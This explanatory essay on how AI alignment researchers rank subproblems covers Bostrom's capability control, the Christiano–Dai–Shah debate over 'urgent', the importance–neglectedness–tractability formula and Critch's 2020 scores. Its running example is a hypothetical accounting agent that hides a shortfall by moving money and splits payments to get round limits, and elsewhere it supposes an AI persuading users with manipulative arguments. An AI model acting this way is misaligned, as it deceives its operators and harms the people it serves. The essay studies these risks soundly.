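# Which AI Alignment Problems Come First, and How Claims of Urgency Are Heard

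## The problems being ranked and what "urgent" can mean

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Its researchers worry about harms ranging from ordinary errors to takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Most of them divide the task into subproblems that one team can work on separately from the rest. The field has fewer researchers and less money than these subproblems could use, so people in it argue about which should come first. When someone calls one subproblem the most urgent, those who work on another often take it as a judgement on their own work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the speaker meant by "urgent", which has at least four meanings in these arguments.

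### Motivation, capability control and specification

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounts. An agent is a program that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. This one reads invoices, pays suppliers and sends the finance director a monthly report.

Motivation, which many researchers call intent alignment, is the problem of building an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose the agent's developers trained it by rewarding reports that human reviewers approved of, and it now pursues approval for its own sake. It finds a $40,000 shortfall in the books, correctly infers that the director would want to know, and moves money between accounts to hide the shortfall. That is a failure of motivation, whereas an agent that pays a supplier twice because it misread a ledger has failed in competence. Competence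 covers an AI's knowledge and ability, including its understanding of what its operator wants.

Capability control means limiting what an AI can do or access, so that it does little harm even if its motives are bad. The company might cap each payment at $5,000 and require a person to approve every new payee. These limits fail if the agent can split a $40,000 payment into eight, or if the password that lets it read the supplier list also lets it edit it.

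Specification is the problem of stating a goal so that achieving it as stated gives people what they actually want. Suppose a company director tells an AI agent to leave no invoice unpaid for more than thirty days. The agent meets this goal by paying every invoice, including several that the company disputes and two that are forged, which leaves the company worse off.

One might object, with some reason, that a sensible employee would have guessed what the director wanted, so the fault lies mainly in the agent's motives or competence, not the wording. A bad specification does the most damage when developers train a system on the stated target itself, because the system can then end up motivated by what they stated instead of what they wanted. The reward for approved reports began as a bad specification and then became a bad motive. The borders between the subproblems therefore depend partly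 on how one chooses to divide them, and a person who ranks them has usually made some of those choices already.

The division between limiting an AI and shaping its aims comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI systems far more capable than people. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the task of getting such a system to do what its developers want. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, listed Bostrom's methods of capability control in *Superintelligence 13* (2014). Boxing limits the AI's contact with the outside world, and incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating benefits it. Stunting restricts its faculties or its information, and tripwires are tests, run without the AI's knowledge, that shut it down if it exceeds a set limit. The alternative is motivation selection, which the philosopher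 John Danaher described in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) as ensuring that the AI has benevolent, or at least unthreatening, motives. Bostrom counted direct specification, which means writing down rules or goals for the AI, as a form of motivation selection, though many researchers now treat specification as a separate problem.

Bostrom's division between capability control and work on motives already suggested a ranking. Grace remarked that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence, since somebody less careful will eventually build one without them. On that view, capability control is useful only because it gives people more time to work on motives. But she also allowed that this might be too pessimistic, because a contained AI could be nearly as useful as one that shares our goals, or could help people reach a more stable situation. Danaher, in a version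 of his summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), stressed that developers must have one method or the other in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be impossible to restrain.

Several other candidates for first place recur in these disputes. Interpretability research tries to read an AI model's reasoning from its internal workings, so that an auditor might catch the company's agent planning to hide the hole. Oversight research looks for ways for people to judge work they could not check unaided, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Coordination between developers means agreements and institutions that keep rival companies from dropping precautions to get ahead. Another candidate is working out what human values are, which even the owners of a perfectly obedient agent would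 need to do to decide what to ask of it.

A list of such candidates need not rank them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes twenty-nine research directions and explicitly declines to argue for any order of priority among them. It adds that its silence about other social problems of AI is not a judgment of their importance. But a researcher deciding what to work on, or a foundation with a limited budget, has to set priorities.

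### Four meanings of "urgent"

A speaker who calls a problem urgent may mean that it would do the greatest harm if nobody solved it. This is a claim about importance, and it implies no deadline by itself, because people could safely leave even an enormous problem for twenty years in some cases.

"Urgent" can also mean that the deadline is near. Bostrom's closing chapter relies on this sense. As Grace summarised it in *Superintelligence 29* (2015), a discovery gives people a piece of information sooner than they would otherwise have had it. The timing hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it matters a lot for AI safety, so the time-sensitive questions should go first. Grace contrasted this with the view of Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that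 he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng granted that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but denied that anyone could do productive work on the problem yet. A commenter in the reading group replied that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the point when safety research becomes feasible might pass unnoticed, and might come too late.

Deadlines of this kind are very hard to set, and a claim of urgency that rests on one is no more certain than the forecast behind it. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that there is too little evidence to settle the question. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reported his own 80 per cent range as 3 to 100 years. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has the advantages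 of being more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected the advice to do only that work.

A long lead time can also be a reason to start early on a problem, even if its deadline is far off. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), called this serial depth. Some work has stages that must be finished in a fixed order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and adding staff late does little to speed it up. He was less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. He also gave a strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Research on a distant danger may aim at the wrong danger, or at the wrong part of the right one, and he thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. When Ord was writing, expert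 surveys put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. His argument for waiting weakens as the deadline gets closer.

Finally, "urgent" may mean under-served, in that the problem receives little work compared with the amount that would be useful. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an explainer on the vocabulary of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good), notes that people hear "neglected" as "no one else is working on it", when the term is supposed to measure how much good one more person would do. There may be no one working on a problem because there is nothing useful to do about it.

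A different problem on the same list can come first under each of the four meanings of "urgent." The figures below are invented for the company with the accounting agent. Bold marks the problem that comes first in each sense.

| Problem | Loss if unsolved | Months until the company needs a solution | Months the work takes | Staff at work, out of those it could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may hide money on purpose | **$50m** | 24 | 12 | 10 of 12 |
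| The agent can get round its payment limits | $4m | **1** | ½ | 4 of 5 |
| Auditors cannot follow the agent's reasoning | $20m | 36 | **33** | 6 of 8 |
| The agent's targets reward the wrong thing | $10m | 12 | 3 | **1 of 6** |

Four managers could each call a different row the most urgent without getting a fact wrong. Subtracting the time the work takes from the time left would settle some of the disagreement, because it gives the latest date for starting on each problem. Work on the payment limits has to start within two weeks. The auditors' problem has the furthest deadline, but work on it has to start within three months, compared with nine for the badly chosen targets and twelve for the hidden money. These dates don't determine which problem deserves the most people.

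### The value of one more person

For that last question there is a standard formula. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines importance, tractability and neglectedness as three ratios:

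good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel, so the product is the good done per extra person or per extra dollar. This is the marginal value of work on the problem, as distinct from the problem's total importance. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains the factors in plainer terms. Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Tractability is the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes in, and it matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals achieve less.

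Suppose that doubling the staff on any problem in the table would solve 20 per cent of it. Only one person works on the agent's targets, so a second doubles the effort and solves a fifth of a $10m problem, which is worth $2m. Ten people already work on the hidden money, so an eleventh adds a tenth to the effort and solves 2 per cent of a $50m problem, which is worth $1m. By the same calculation, a new member of staff is worth about $670,000 on the auditors' problem and $200,000 on the payment limits. An extra person is worth more on the agent's targets than on the hidden money, even though the problem is smaller, because fewer people work on it. The payment limits come last, although the company needs them within a month, because this form of the formula has no term for time. Anyone who uses "urgent" to refer to a deadline or a lead time has to account for that separately.

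The ranking is also sensitive to tractability, the factor people know least about. If doubling the staff would solve half of the hidden-money problem instead of a fifth, the eleventh person there is worth $2.5m and the order at the top reverses. 80,000 Hours considers tractability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, since it requires a prediction while the other two mostly require measurement. Ranking alignment subproblems is a matter of strategy within a cause. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* adds that disagreements of this kind tend to depend on tractability and "can get vicious", while importance tends to determine which broad cause effective altruists choose.

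80,000 Hours warns that a narrow, well-chosen problem will tend to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does beside global health, and that a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it. It also insists on using the same definition of a problem when scoring importance and neglectedness. A researcher breaks this rule by counting all the harm that badly motivated AI could do but only the dozen people working on one technique for preventing it. The organisation has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of one hundred on its scale. By that standard, the tenfold gap between the best and worst rows of the company's table is too small for reasonable confidence in their order.

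All of this assumes that one can value each problem separately and compare the results. That is reasonable for malaria and factory farming, but it fails for problems that people must solve together. Suppose the company can safely leave the agent unsupervised only if its motives are sound, its competence is adequate and its targets are right, and that the chances of achieving these in time are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. If the three are independent, the chance of a safe result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.24. Raising the chance for targets from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.081 to the total, while raising the chance for motives from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.027. Work on targets is therefore worth three times as much at the margin, and a manager could fairly call it the most urgent. Yet if the company stopped its work on motives and that chance fell to 0.1, the total would drop below 0.03, even if the ranking had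 been sound. There is also no good way to divide the loss among the problems, since a failure in any one of them causes all of it.

Safeguards that duplicate one another also break the assumption, but in the opposite way. Sound motives and tight payment limits can each prevent a theft, so the company suffers one only if both fail. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate the risk for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single better technique. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that several techniques share many of those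 conditions. They infer that researchers should often prefer a technique that is more prone to failure if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. For the accounting agent, a second payment cap that relies on the same password as the first would add almost no protection, while even a mediocre auditor who checks the bank's own records might add a good deal.

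## Christiano's claim that motivation is the most urgent part, 2018

In April 2018 Paul Christiano published "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", a short essay that defined the term and also ranked the subproblems. Christiano had finished a doctorate in learning theory the year before and gone to work on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021). He wanted a name for the problem he worked on. He called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and defined the alignment problem as building powerful AI systems that are aligned in this sense.

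Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it. The assistant may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano counted the assistant as aligned in all these cases because the assistant is still trying to do what the employer wants.

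Christiano gave the example of an AI that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges. He called this behaviour aligned, relying on a distinction philosophers draw between two readings of a phrase like "A wants what H wants", where A is the AI and H is its operator. On the *de dicto* reading, A wants to do whatever H wants but may be wrong about what that is. The AI that buys apples fits this reading. It does not fit the *de re* reading, on which A wants the particular thing that H in fact wants, here oranges.

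Christiano accepted that a broader definition, or the *de re* reading, was defensible. He liked them less because they bring in many subproblems that he thought were "much less urgent" and likely to need totally different techniques. Needing different techniques is a reason to separate problems, but it has no bearing on which matters more. His claim that the subproblems are less urgent does rank them, and he did not argue for that ranking in the essay.

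Wei Dai, an independent writer on AI safety, asked Christiano which problems were less urgent and why. Christiano's partial list included AI that is better at inventing physical technology than at diplomacy or philosophy, AI that makes social control or manipulation easier, and AI that lets a small group with large resources do enormous damage. He said these were fine problems to work on, but that anyone who called them important needed a separate argument, because the usual case for alignment did not cover them. That case was that a failure of alignment would have predictable and very bad consequences in the short term, and that the problem looked very tractable. Christiano's "urgent" therefore combines importance with a near deadline, and tractability strengthens the claim, but how neglected a problem is plays no part.

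### Two ways of dividing the problem

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, supplied the essay's missing argument in a comment on it. He compared two ways of dividing the task of building AI systems that do what people want. Researchers had usually divided it into definition and optimisation. They would first define the behaviour they wanted, which is roughly the subproblem of specification, and then work out how to get a system to produce it. Shah read Christiano as dividing it into motivation and competence instead, with motivation coming first.

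Shah preferred the second division mainly because it isolates "the major, urgent difficulty in a single subproblem". An AI that is trying to help will make mistakes, but he thought these were much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Dividing the problem into definition and optimisation does not isolate the urgent difficulty, because a serious error in either can be disastrous and developers have to solve both.

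He also thought that small errors do less damage under the second division. If a definition is slightly wrong, a powerful system will push hard towards the wrong target, and by Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it) the result may be very bad. A slightly wrong motive might do less harm, because an AI that mostly wants to help has some reason to let people correct it, and its motives might then drift back towards what people intended. Shah was optimistic about this but noted that it depends a lot on what "slightly worse" means for a motive.

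Another of his reasons was that people seem to solve the motivation problem but not the other two. He could imagine a person honestly trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best behaviour for his goals or carry it out. Researchers had also spent a long time modelling AI systems as expected utility maximisers, which score every possible outcome and pick the action with the highest average score. According to Shah, this had produced many negative results and few positive ones.

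He also listed drawbacks: the new division was informal, and hardly anyone had worked within it. Many researchers also believed that any sufficiently intelligent system would behave like a utility maximiser whatever its designers intended, so the old difficulties would return. Shah did not find that argument compelling.

Dai doubted that motivation and competence can be separated this neatly. He imagined a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H. To make the imitation more competent, the developers give it a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that leads the oracle to work against H, and the world ends. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation neither wanted nor foresaw the result. Dai answered that once the oracle starts on the unsafe question, the system as a whole is no longer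 trying to do what H wants. Christiano said that the oracle is not aligned when it receives such questions, and that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask them.

According to that answer, whether a system is aligned depends on its situation as well as on the system itself. Knowing which questions are safe to ask seems like a form of competence, but without it the combined system ends up with bad motives, so a developer who puts motivation first cannot leave all work on competence for later.

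Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for learning systems, raised a related objection. She thought intent alignment was too ill-defined for Christiano and Shah to rely on it as much as they did, and too weak a condition where it was clear. A system might infer its user's goals from the user's behaviour, make bad assumptions about how people behave, and adopt an entirely wrong goal. She asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from pursuing something unrelated to it. When Shah asked why the remaining problems were urgent, she replied that even work on an unlikely risk can be urgent if the risk is great and a solution could take long compared with the time left. Christiano had not been talking about urgency in this sense, where work is urgent because it needs a long lead time.

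Shah answered with a puzzle in which you must say whether a fair coin tossed 21 times came up heads or tails more often. Machine A is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. Machine B never errs, but you have only an even chance of finishing it in time. Machine A is the better choice despite its errors. With it you would be right about 97% of the time, since a misreport matters only when the count is close. If you chose machine B you would be right 75% of the time, because half the time you wouldn't finish it and would have to guess.

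The puzzle is a good reply to anyone who insists on a perfect solution, which is all Shah claimed for it. But machine A's errors are small and independent of one another, and twenty-one misreports in the same direction would make it useless. Kosoy was worried about systematic errors. Her example was an AI that wrongly reasons its way to believing it lives in a simulation, and acts on that belief with the best intentions.

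### How a well-meaning AI could corrupt human values

Dai thought Shah's division could be very useful for breaking up the work, but he objected that the line between motivation and competence does not match the line between urgent and less urgent problems. The new division put some problems he considered crucial under competence, with at least a hint that they mattered less. Two he named were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs.

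Dai also described how an AI might damage its users' values without meaning to. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that happen to trigger an error, and in conditions unlike those of their training. He saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A helpful AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It could offer them options that are hard to refuse, like much stronger versions of today's games and social media. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even at the user's request. For example, an AI might try ten thousand explanations of a moral question and keep the one its user finds most convincing. That search may well select the explanation that best exploits the user's weaknesses, even though the AI is trying to help and is therefore aligned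 by Christiano's definition.

Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people work out their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had. Dai agreed that it would see this but thought that helping was much harder. He also doubted that the AI could tell which actions to avoid, since what counts as high-impact depends on the values people have yet to work out. For example, if preventing suffering is all that matters, then perhaps everyone should be trying to stop the spread of life into space, and spending resources on anything else is already an irreversible mistake.

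Shah was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, but he thought that problem was further away and so less urgent. Dai replied that some people should work on it now even if it is distant. If it turns out to be very hard, evidence of the difficulty could persuade governments to delay advanced AI, and that evidence is useful only if it arrives early.

The sharpest exchange was about whether society could deal with such problems through laws and norms instead of research. Shah expected that people could agree to hold back technologies that might corrupt them. Dai asked why the same reasoning did not make motivation less urgent too, since people could agree to delay AI until they had solved it. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, whereas norms about the uses of advanced AI had not yet been settled, and that people find it easier to restrict what they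 will do later than to stop what they are already doing. Dai then asked whether "humans can coordinate" would have been a good reason to neglect alignment when AI development had barely begun. This was a hard question for Shah because the world had not coordinated on AI when it was easy to do so, and he needed a reason to expect better next time.

Some of the disagreement was about what it means for values to go wrong. Christiano described the problem as one in which society's values change over time and people have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this takes a side in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Mathematicians, for example, want their beliefs to be true, not just to develop in a way they prefer. If there are moral truths, or if each person has true values that they could be mistaken about, a civilisation might settle on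 the wrong values with everyone's approval and lose most of what mattered. Dai thought Christiano's wording made this loss sound smaller, because whatever values people end up with are at least their own. Christiano did not accept that his wording made the problem easier. He avoided the word "corruption" because people took it to mean that values should never change.

### The two arguments and their numbers

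Dai thought that the risk from well-meaning AI was as large as the risk from badly motivated AI, but said he was not sure how to argue the point with Christiano. Christiano answered that a person who thinks a risk is very large should be able to give the reasons, and he set out the argument for motivation as a model:

1. If people built AI with their current understanding, there is a good chance that it would not be trying to do what they wanted, or anything close enough to leave the future with substantial value.
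2. If the AI was competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future.
3. There is a significant risk that people will not understand the problem much better by the time they can build such an AI.
4. There is a significant risk that they will build it anyway.

He then wrote a case for worrying about value corruption, though he was the one who doubted it:

1. The values that people pursue may be very sensitive to changes in their surroundings.
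2. The change within a single generation might be enough to destroy half of the future's value.
3. AI may speed up such changes far more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent them. Christiano put the chance of this at perhaps 50 per cent.
4. How much damage occurs may depend on how well people understand prevention when advanced AI arrives.
5. They may understand it poorly now, with a realistic prospect of understanding it much better.

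Christiano called this second story "kind of conjunctive", meaning that it holds only if several things are all true. The same is true of his own four-step argument. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all four would have a 24 per cent chance. The two arguments therefore differ less in their number of steps than in how probable Christiano found each step.

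He gave two reasons for finding the second argument weaker. First, people who cared about the issue could already protect their values fairly well if they had an aligned AI to compete and deal with the world for them. In the extreme case, they could isolate themselves from outside pressure, reflect at their own pace, and take control of their resources only when ready. His second reason was that most people do not care how their values change, so more research would not remove the main obstacle. Dai drew the opposite conclusion from this indifference. If users do not care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over how values change, and a small number of designers is easier to persuade than the whole public.

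Both men offered only rough estimates. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within twenty "subjective years", which are measured roughly by how much happens in them instead of by the calendar. In that event he expected failures of alignment to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. A third of 20 per cent, spread over twenty years, gives his figure of about 0.3 per cent a year. He guessed that work on the direction of society's values was about ten times less cost-effective. Dai put both risks above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. They therefore disagreed almost entirely about value corruption, not motivation.

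Dai and Christiano were not always comparing the same quantity. Dai took the factor of ten to mean that Christiano expected corruption of values to reduce the value of the future by about 2 per cent, and he could not reconcile this with the public's indifference to the problem. Christiano explained that his factor referred to the cost-effectiveness of work, not the total value at risk.

Some of Christiano's later guesses were closer to Dai's. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he described intent alignment as one step towards the wider goal of letting people think about what they want without pressure to compete for money and power. In the comments he guessed at a 10 per cent risk from "easy" failures of such thinking, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from "hard" ones. Another commenter put the risk at more than half. Failures of deliberation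 are not quite the same as value corruption, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of 2018. But a total near 20 per cent is much more than a tenth of what Christiano had expected to lose through bad motives. As a remedy, he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment so that nobody could lock in a bad view early, which is mostly a matter of policy.

### Where the next researcher should go

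Dai then argued that even on Christiano's view, at least two people should be working on value corruption. He counted about twenty full-time researchers working mostly on motivation and, as far as he knew, none on value corruption. He suggested as a rule of thumb that a risk ten times bigger than another should have about ten times as many people working on it. Christiano agreed that this was roughly right. He would adjust it for tractability, perhaps giving more tractable risks two to ten times the resources per unit of risk, but he was happy with ten people on motivation for each one on values.

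The rule follows from a simple assumption about diminishing returns, namely that each doubling of the staff on a problem does the same amount of good. If V stands for how much a problem matters and n for the number of people working on it, then

benefit = V × ln n

benefit of the next worker ≈ V ÷ n

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best split of a fixed staff makes V ÷ n equal for both problems, since otherwise somebody could do more good by moving. The number of people on each problem is then proportional to V, which is Dai's rule. Strictly speaking, V has to include tractability as well as importance, which explains Christiano's adjustment.

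If motivation has a V of 10 and a staff of 20, and value corruption has a V of 1 and a staff of 1, the next person is worth 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, on motivation and 1 ÷ 1, or 1, on value corruption. That person should therefore join value corruption, even though it is the less important problem. (The formula fails with a staff of zero, because it makes the first worker infinitely valuable.) The logarithms themselves are more accurate for such small numbers, and they give 0.49 and 0.69, so the order is the same. A third person on value corruption would add only 0.41, so the person after next should work on motivation.

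The result also depends heavily on what "ten times" means. The table shows three readings of the disagreement, with the staff at 20 and 1 in each. The last column gives the best split of the 22 people there will be once the next person joins.

| Reading | V for motivation | V for value corruption | Next person on motivation | Next person on value corruption | Best split of 22 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
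| Motivation matters ten times as much | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 and 2 |
| The two matter equally, as Dai believed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 and 11 |
| The next person does ten times as much good on motivation | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | All 22 on motivation, nearly |

Christiano's remark about cost-effectiveness fits the first row if he was comparing equal amounts of work on each problem, in which case ten people to one is the right ratio. It fits the third row if he was comparing the effect of adding one more person to each in 2018, in which case hardly anyone should have worked on value corruption. His acceptance of the ten-to-one ratio suggests the first reading. He also wrote that calling X more urgent than Y is compatible with wanting ten people on X for each person on Y, and even with thinking that the next investment in Y might do more good.

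This is a reasonable use of "urgent", but few readers would guess that meaning. A student who read in 2018 that motivation was the most urgent part would probably have concluded that they should work on motivation. Given the numbers in the first row, which are close to those Christiano accepted, they would have done more good by working on value corruption.

The argument that safety researchers should favour motivation because competence is less neglected has a similar flaw. Companies already put most of their AI research into making systems more capable, so a safety researcher adds little by working on competence as a whole. But work on ordinary capabilities may do little for the parts of competence Dai had in mind, such as an AI's ability to help with philosophical questions or to notice that its user is being manipulated, so the same conclusion does not follow for them. In 2025, Dai returned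 to the question of which safety problems receive too little work.

### What Christiano conceded

Dai also objected to the word "alignment" itself. He felt that using it, even where it clearly had Christiano's meaning, implied that he agreed with Christiano about which subproblems should come first.

Christiano replied that it is bad to use a definition to implicitly raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have written the sentence about "much less urgent" subproblems. He did not think it obvious that alignment had a higher priority than the problems Dai had named, or than other aspects of safety. He mostly wanted a category that he could discuss separately, so that people could compare its value with that of other problems.

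Later in the discussion Dai asked him not to put people off value corruption so strongly that they never looked into it and formed their own view. Christiano agreed to be more careful. In the same comment he repeated that motivation contains the most urgent or important part of the problem, and said he was comfortable saying so, though he could hedge more. He promised to soften the essay, then added a note that partly took this back, saying that on reflection its language "basically reflects what I meant". He thought the broad definition was worse because it mixed important problems with many less important ones, while the narrow definition picked out a single important problem and was not meant to cover them all. The sentence he had said he should not have written remained in the essay.

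So Christiano stopped using a definition to settle priorities, but he kept the ranking. His original sentence is literally consistent with this, since he had called "many" of the excluded subproblems less urgent, not all of them. But a reader could not tell which ones he would have excepted, and Dai reasonably feared that value corruption would be dismissed as less urgent along with the rest. Shah said he would support using motivation and competence simply as a division, without suggesting that one is urgent and the other is not, but he suspected it was already too late for that.

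Softening the sentence would not have answered Dai's objection to the word "alignment," which was becoming the name of the whole field. When a writer uses a field's name for one of its subproblems, people working on the others can find their work excluded from the field, even if nobody has criticized it.

### The dispute over the word since 2018

Dai also warned that he and Christiano could seem to agree while recommending different work. If Christiano said that AI alignment was the most urgent problem, listeners might think he meant the broad sense of the term, and if Dai said it, they might think he meant the narrow one.

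Dai and Christiano both claimed support for their definitions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had helped to introduce the word "alignment". Dai cited an article on the reference site Arbital that defined AI alignment as research on how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano cited a 2014 MIRI paper that called a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, which he thought was basically what he meant. He had earlier written about "AI control", and took up "alignment" in 2017 at the suggestion of Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. He proposed keeping "alignment" for the narrow problem and using "beneficial AI" for the broad one. Dai liked those terms and would have accepted them if everyone had switched together, but that never happened.

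Christiano changed his own term for the narrow problem to "intent alignment". His *AI alignment landscape* (2019, posted as paulfchristiano) maps the field, with separate main branches for alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Shah noticed that the map applies an "alignment tax", the extra technical burden of making a system safe, only to the alignment branch. Christiano could still say which branch matters most, but he would have to do so separately from the map.

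Dai and Christiano argued about the history again some years later. Christiano admitted he had misread the date of the Arbital article, and that its broad usage came before his. He still thought the broad definition was extremely bad. He argued that almost everyone who works on AI believes their work will help it produce good outcomes, so nearly all of them could call their work alignment, including people who only make systems more capable. Dai wanted the field to return to the broad meaning, or to say "AI x-safety" (short for existential safety) where people might be confused.

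Other writers disagree on how to divide up the meanings. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* proposes "aimability" for getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. These terms would separate the question of what people should value from competence and give it a name, which was part of what Dai wanted. They help less with his worry about manipulation, which fits neither term well. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, a definition under which the AI that bought apples is not aligned.

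Newer accounts do not settle the history either. *Alignment and safety part one* traces "AI alignment" to the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone. The essay's second part, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, adds that people also used the word early on for the whole community concerned with such risks, and for any technical work that might reduce them. Its main complaint is that the confusion makes things look safer than they are. A developer who calls a model aligned may mean only that it seems to follow instructions, with no proof that it can be trusted. The essay also distinguishes intent alignment from value alignment, but it defines the first as an AI that "behaves as intended". Christiano had adopted that term to separate trying from succeeding, as when an AI tries to bring home what someone wants but brings apples instead of oranges.

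## Critch's scores for research areas, 2020

At the end of May 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger published a report on twenty-nine research directions, which they declined to rank. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger at an AI institute in Montreal. They wanted to show researchers who already worried about human extinction how they might begin to think about it technically. They chose directions from very different parts of AI to avoid overlooking ways the technology could develop, and discussed the possible side effects of each. They wrote that excluding every direction that might do harm would have left them with a very empty document.

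They argued that once one person can delegate a task to one AI system, others will copy the arrangement many times over, so researchers have to consider the dangers that arise as these systems affect one another. They also expected governments and other groups to want a say in any AI powerful enough to threaten extinction, and doubted that a system with a single overseer would satisfy those groups.

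In November 2020, Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, in which he scored ten existing research areas. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing fields.

Critch defined existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. He distinguished this from alignment, which he defined narrowly as getting an AI to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Christiano had also separated the two, but Critch reached almost the opposite conclusion about priorities. He thought further work on alignment would generally do little for existential safety.

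### The columns and the scores

Critch scored each area out of ten in five columns. Helpfulness to existential safety is his estimate of whether the ways people will use the area's results will make extinction less likely. He did not assume that only safety-minded people would use them. Educational value is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would gain from studying or working in the area.

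The other three columns give the area's neglect in 2015, its neglect in 2020 and a forecast of its neglect in 2030. Neglect here means how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought was needed. This differs from neglectedness in the formula for marginal value, since an area can have many excited researchers and still score high on Critch's measure if they have made little progress.

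Six of his ten areas are shown here.

| Area | What its researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI reliable in conditions unlike its training | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach AI what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
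| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Make an AI's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave helpfulness scores of 2 to training many AI systems together, 4 to preventing side effects, and 6 each to fairness and human-robot interaction.

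Critch's table has no row for intent alignment, which Christiano had put first. Critch scored only areas where groups of people were already publishing results, and he thought there was too little public technical writing on intent alignment to criticise. He saw it as a possible direction for alignment research. The closest area in the table is preference learning, which is at the bottom.

### Why commercial work scored low and social problems scored high

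Much of the table follows from a guess about what companies will do without encouragement. A company can't sell a system that fails when conditions change, so it will pay for robustness research. Companies will also pay for preference learning, because advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. Someone who joins either field therefore adds little to what industry would have done, and Critch also thought the results would mostly help companies release powerful AI sooner.

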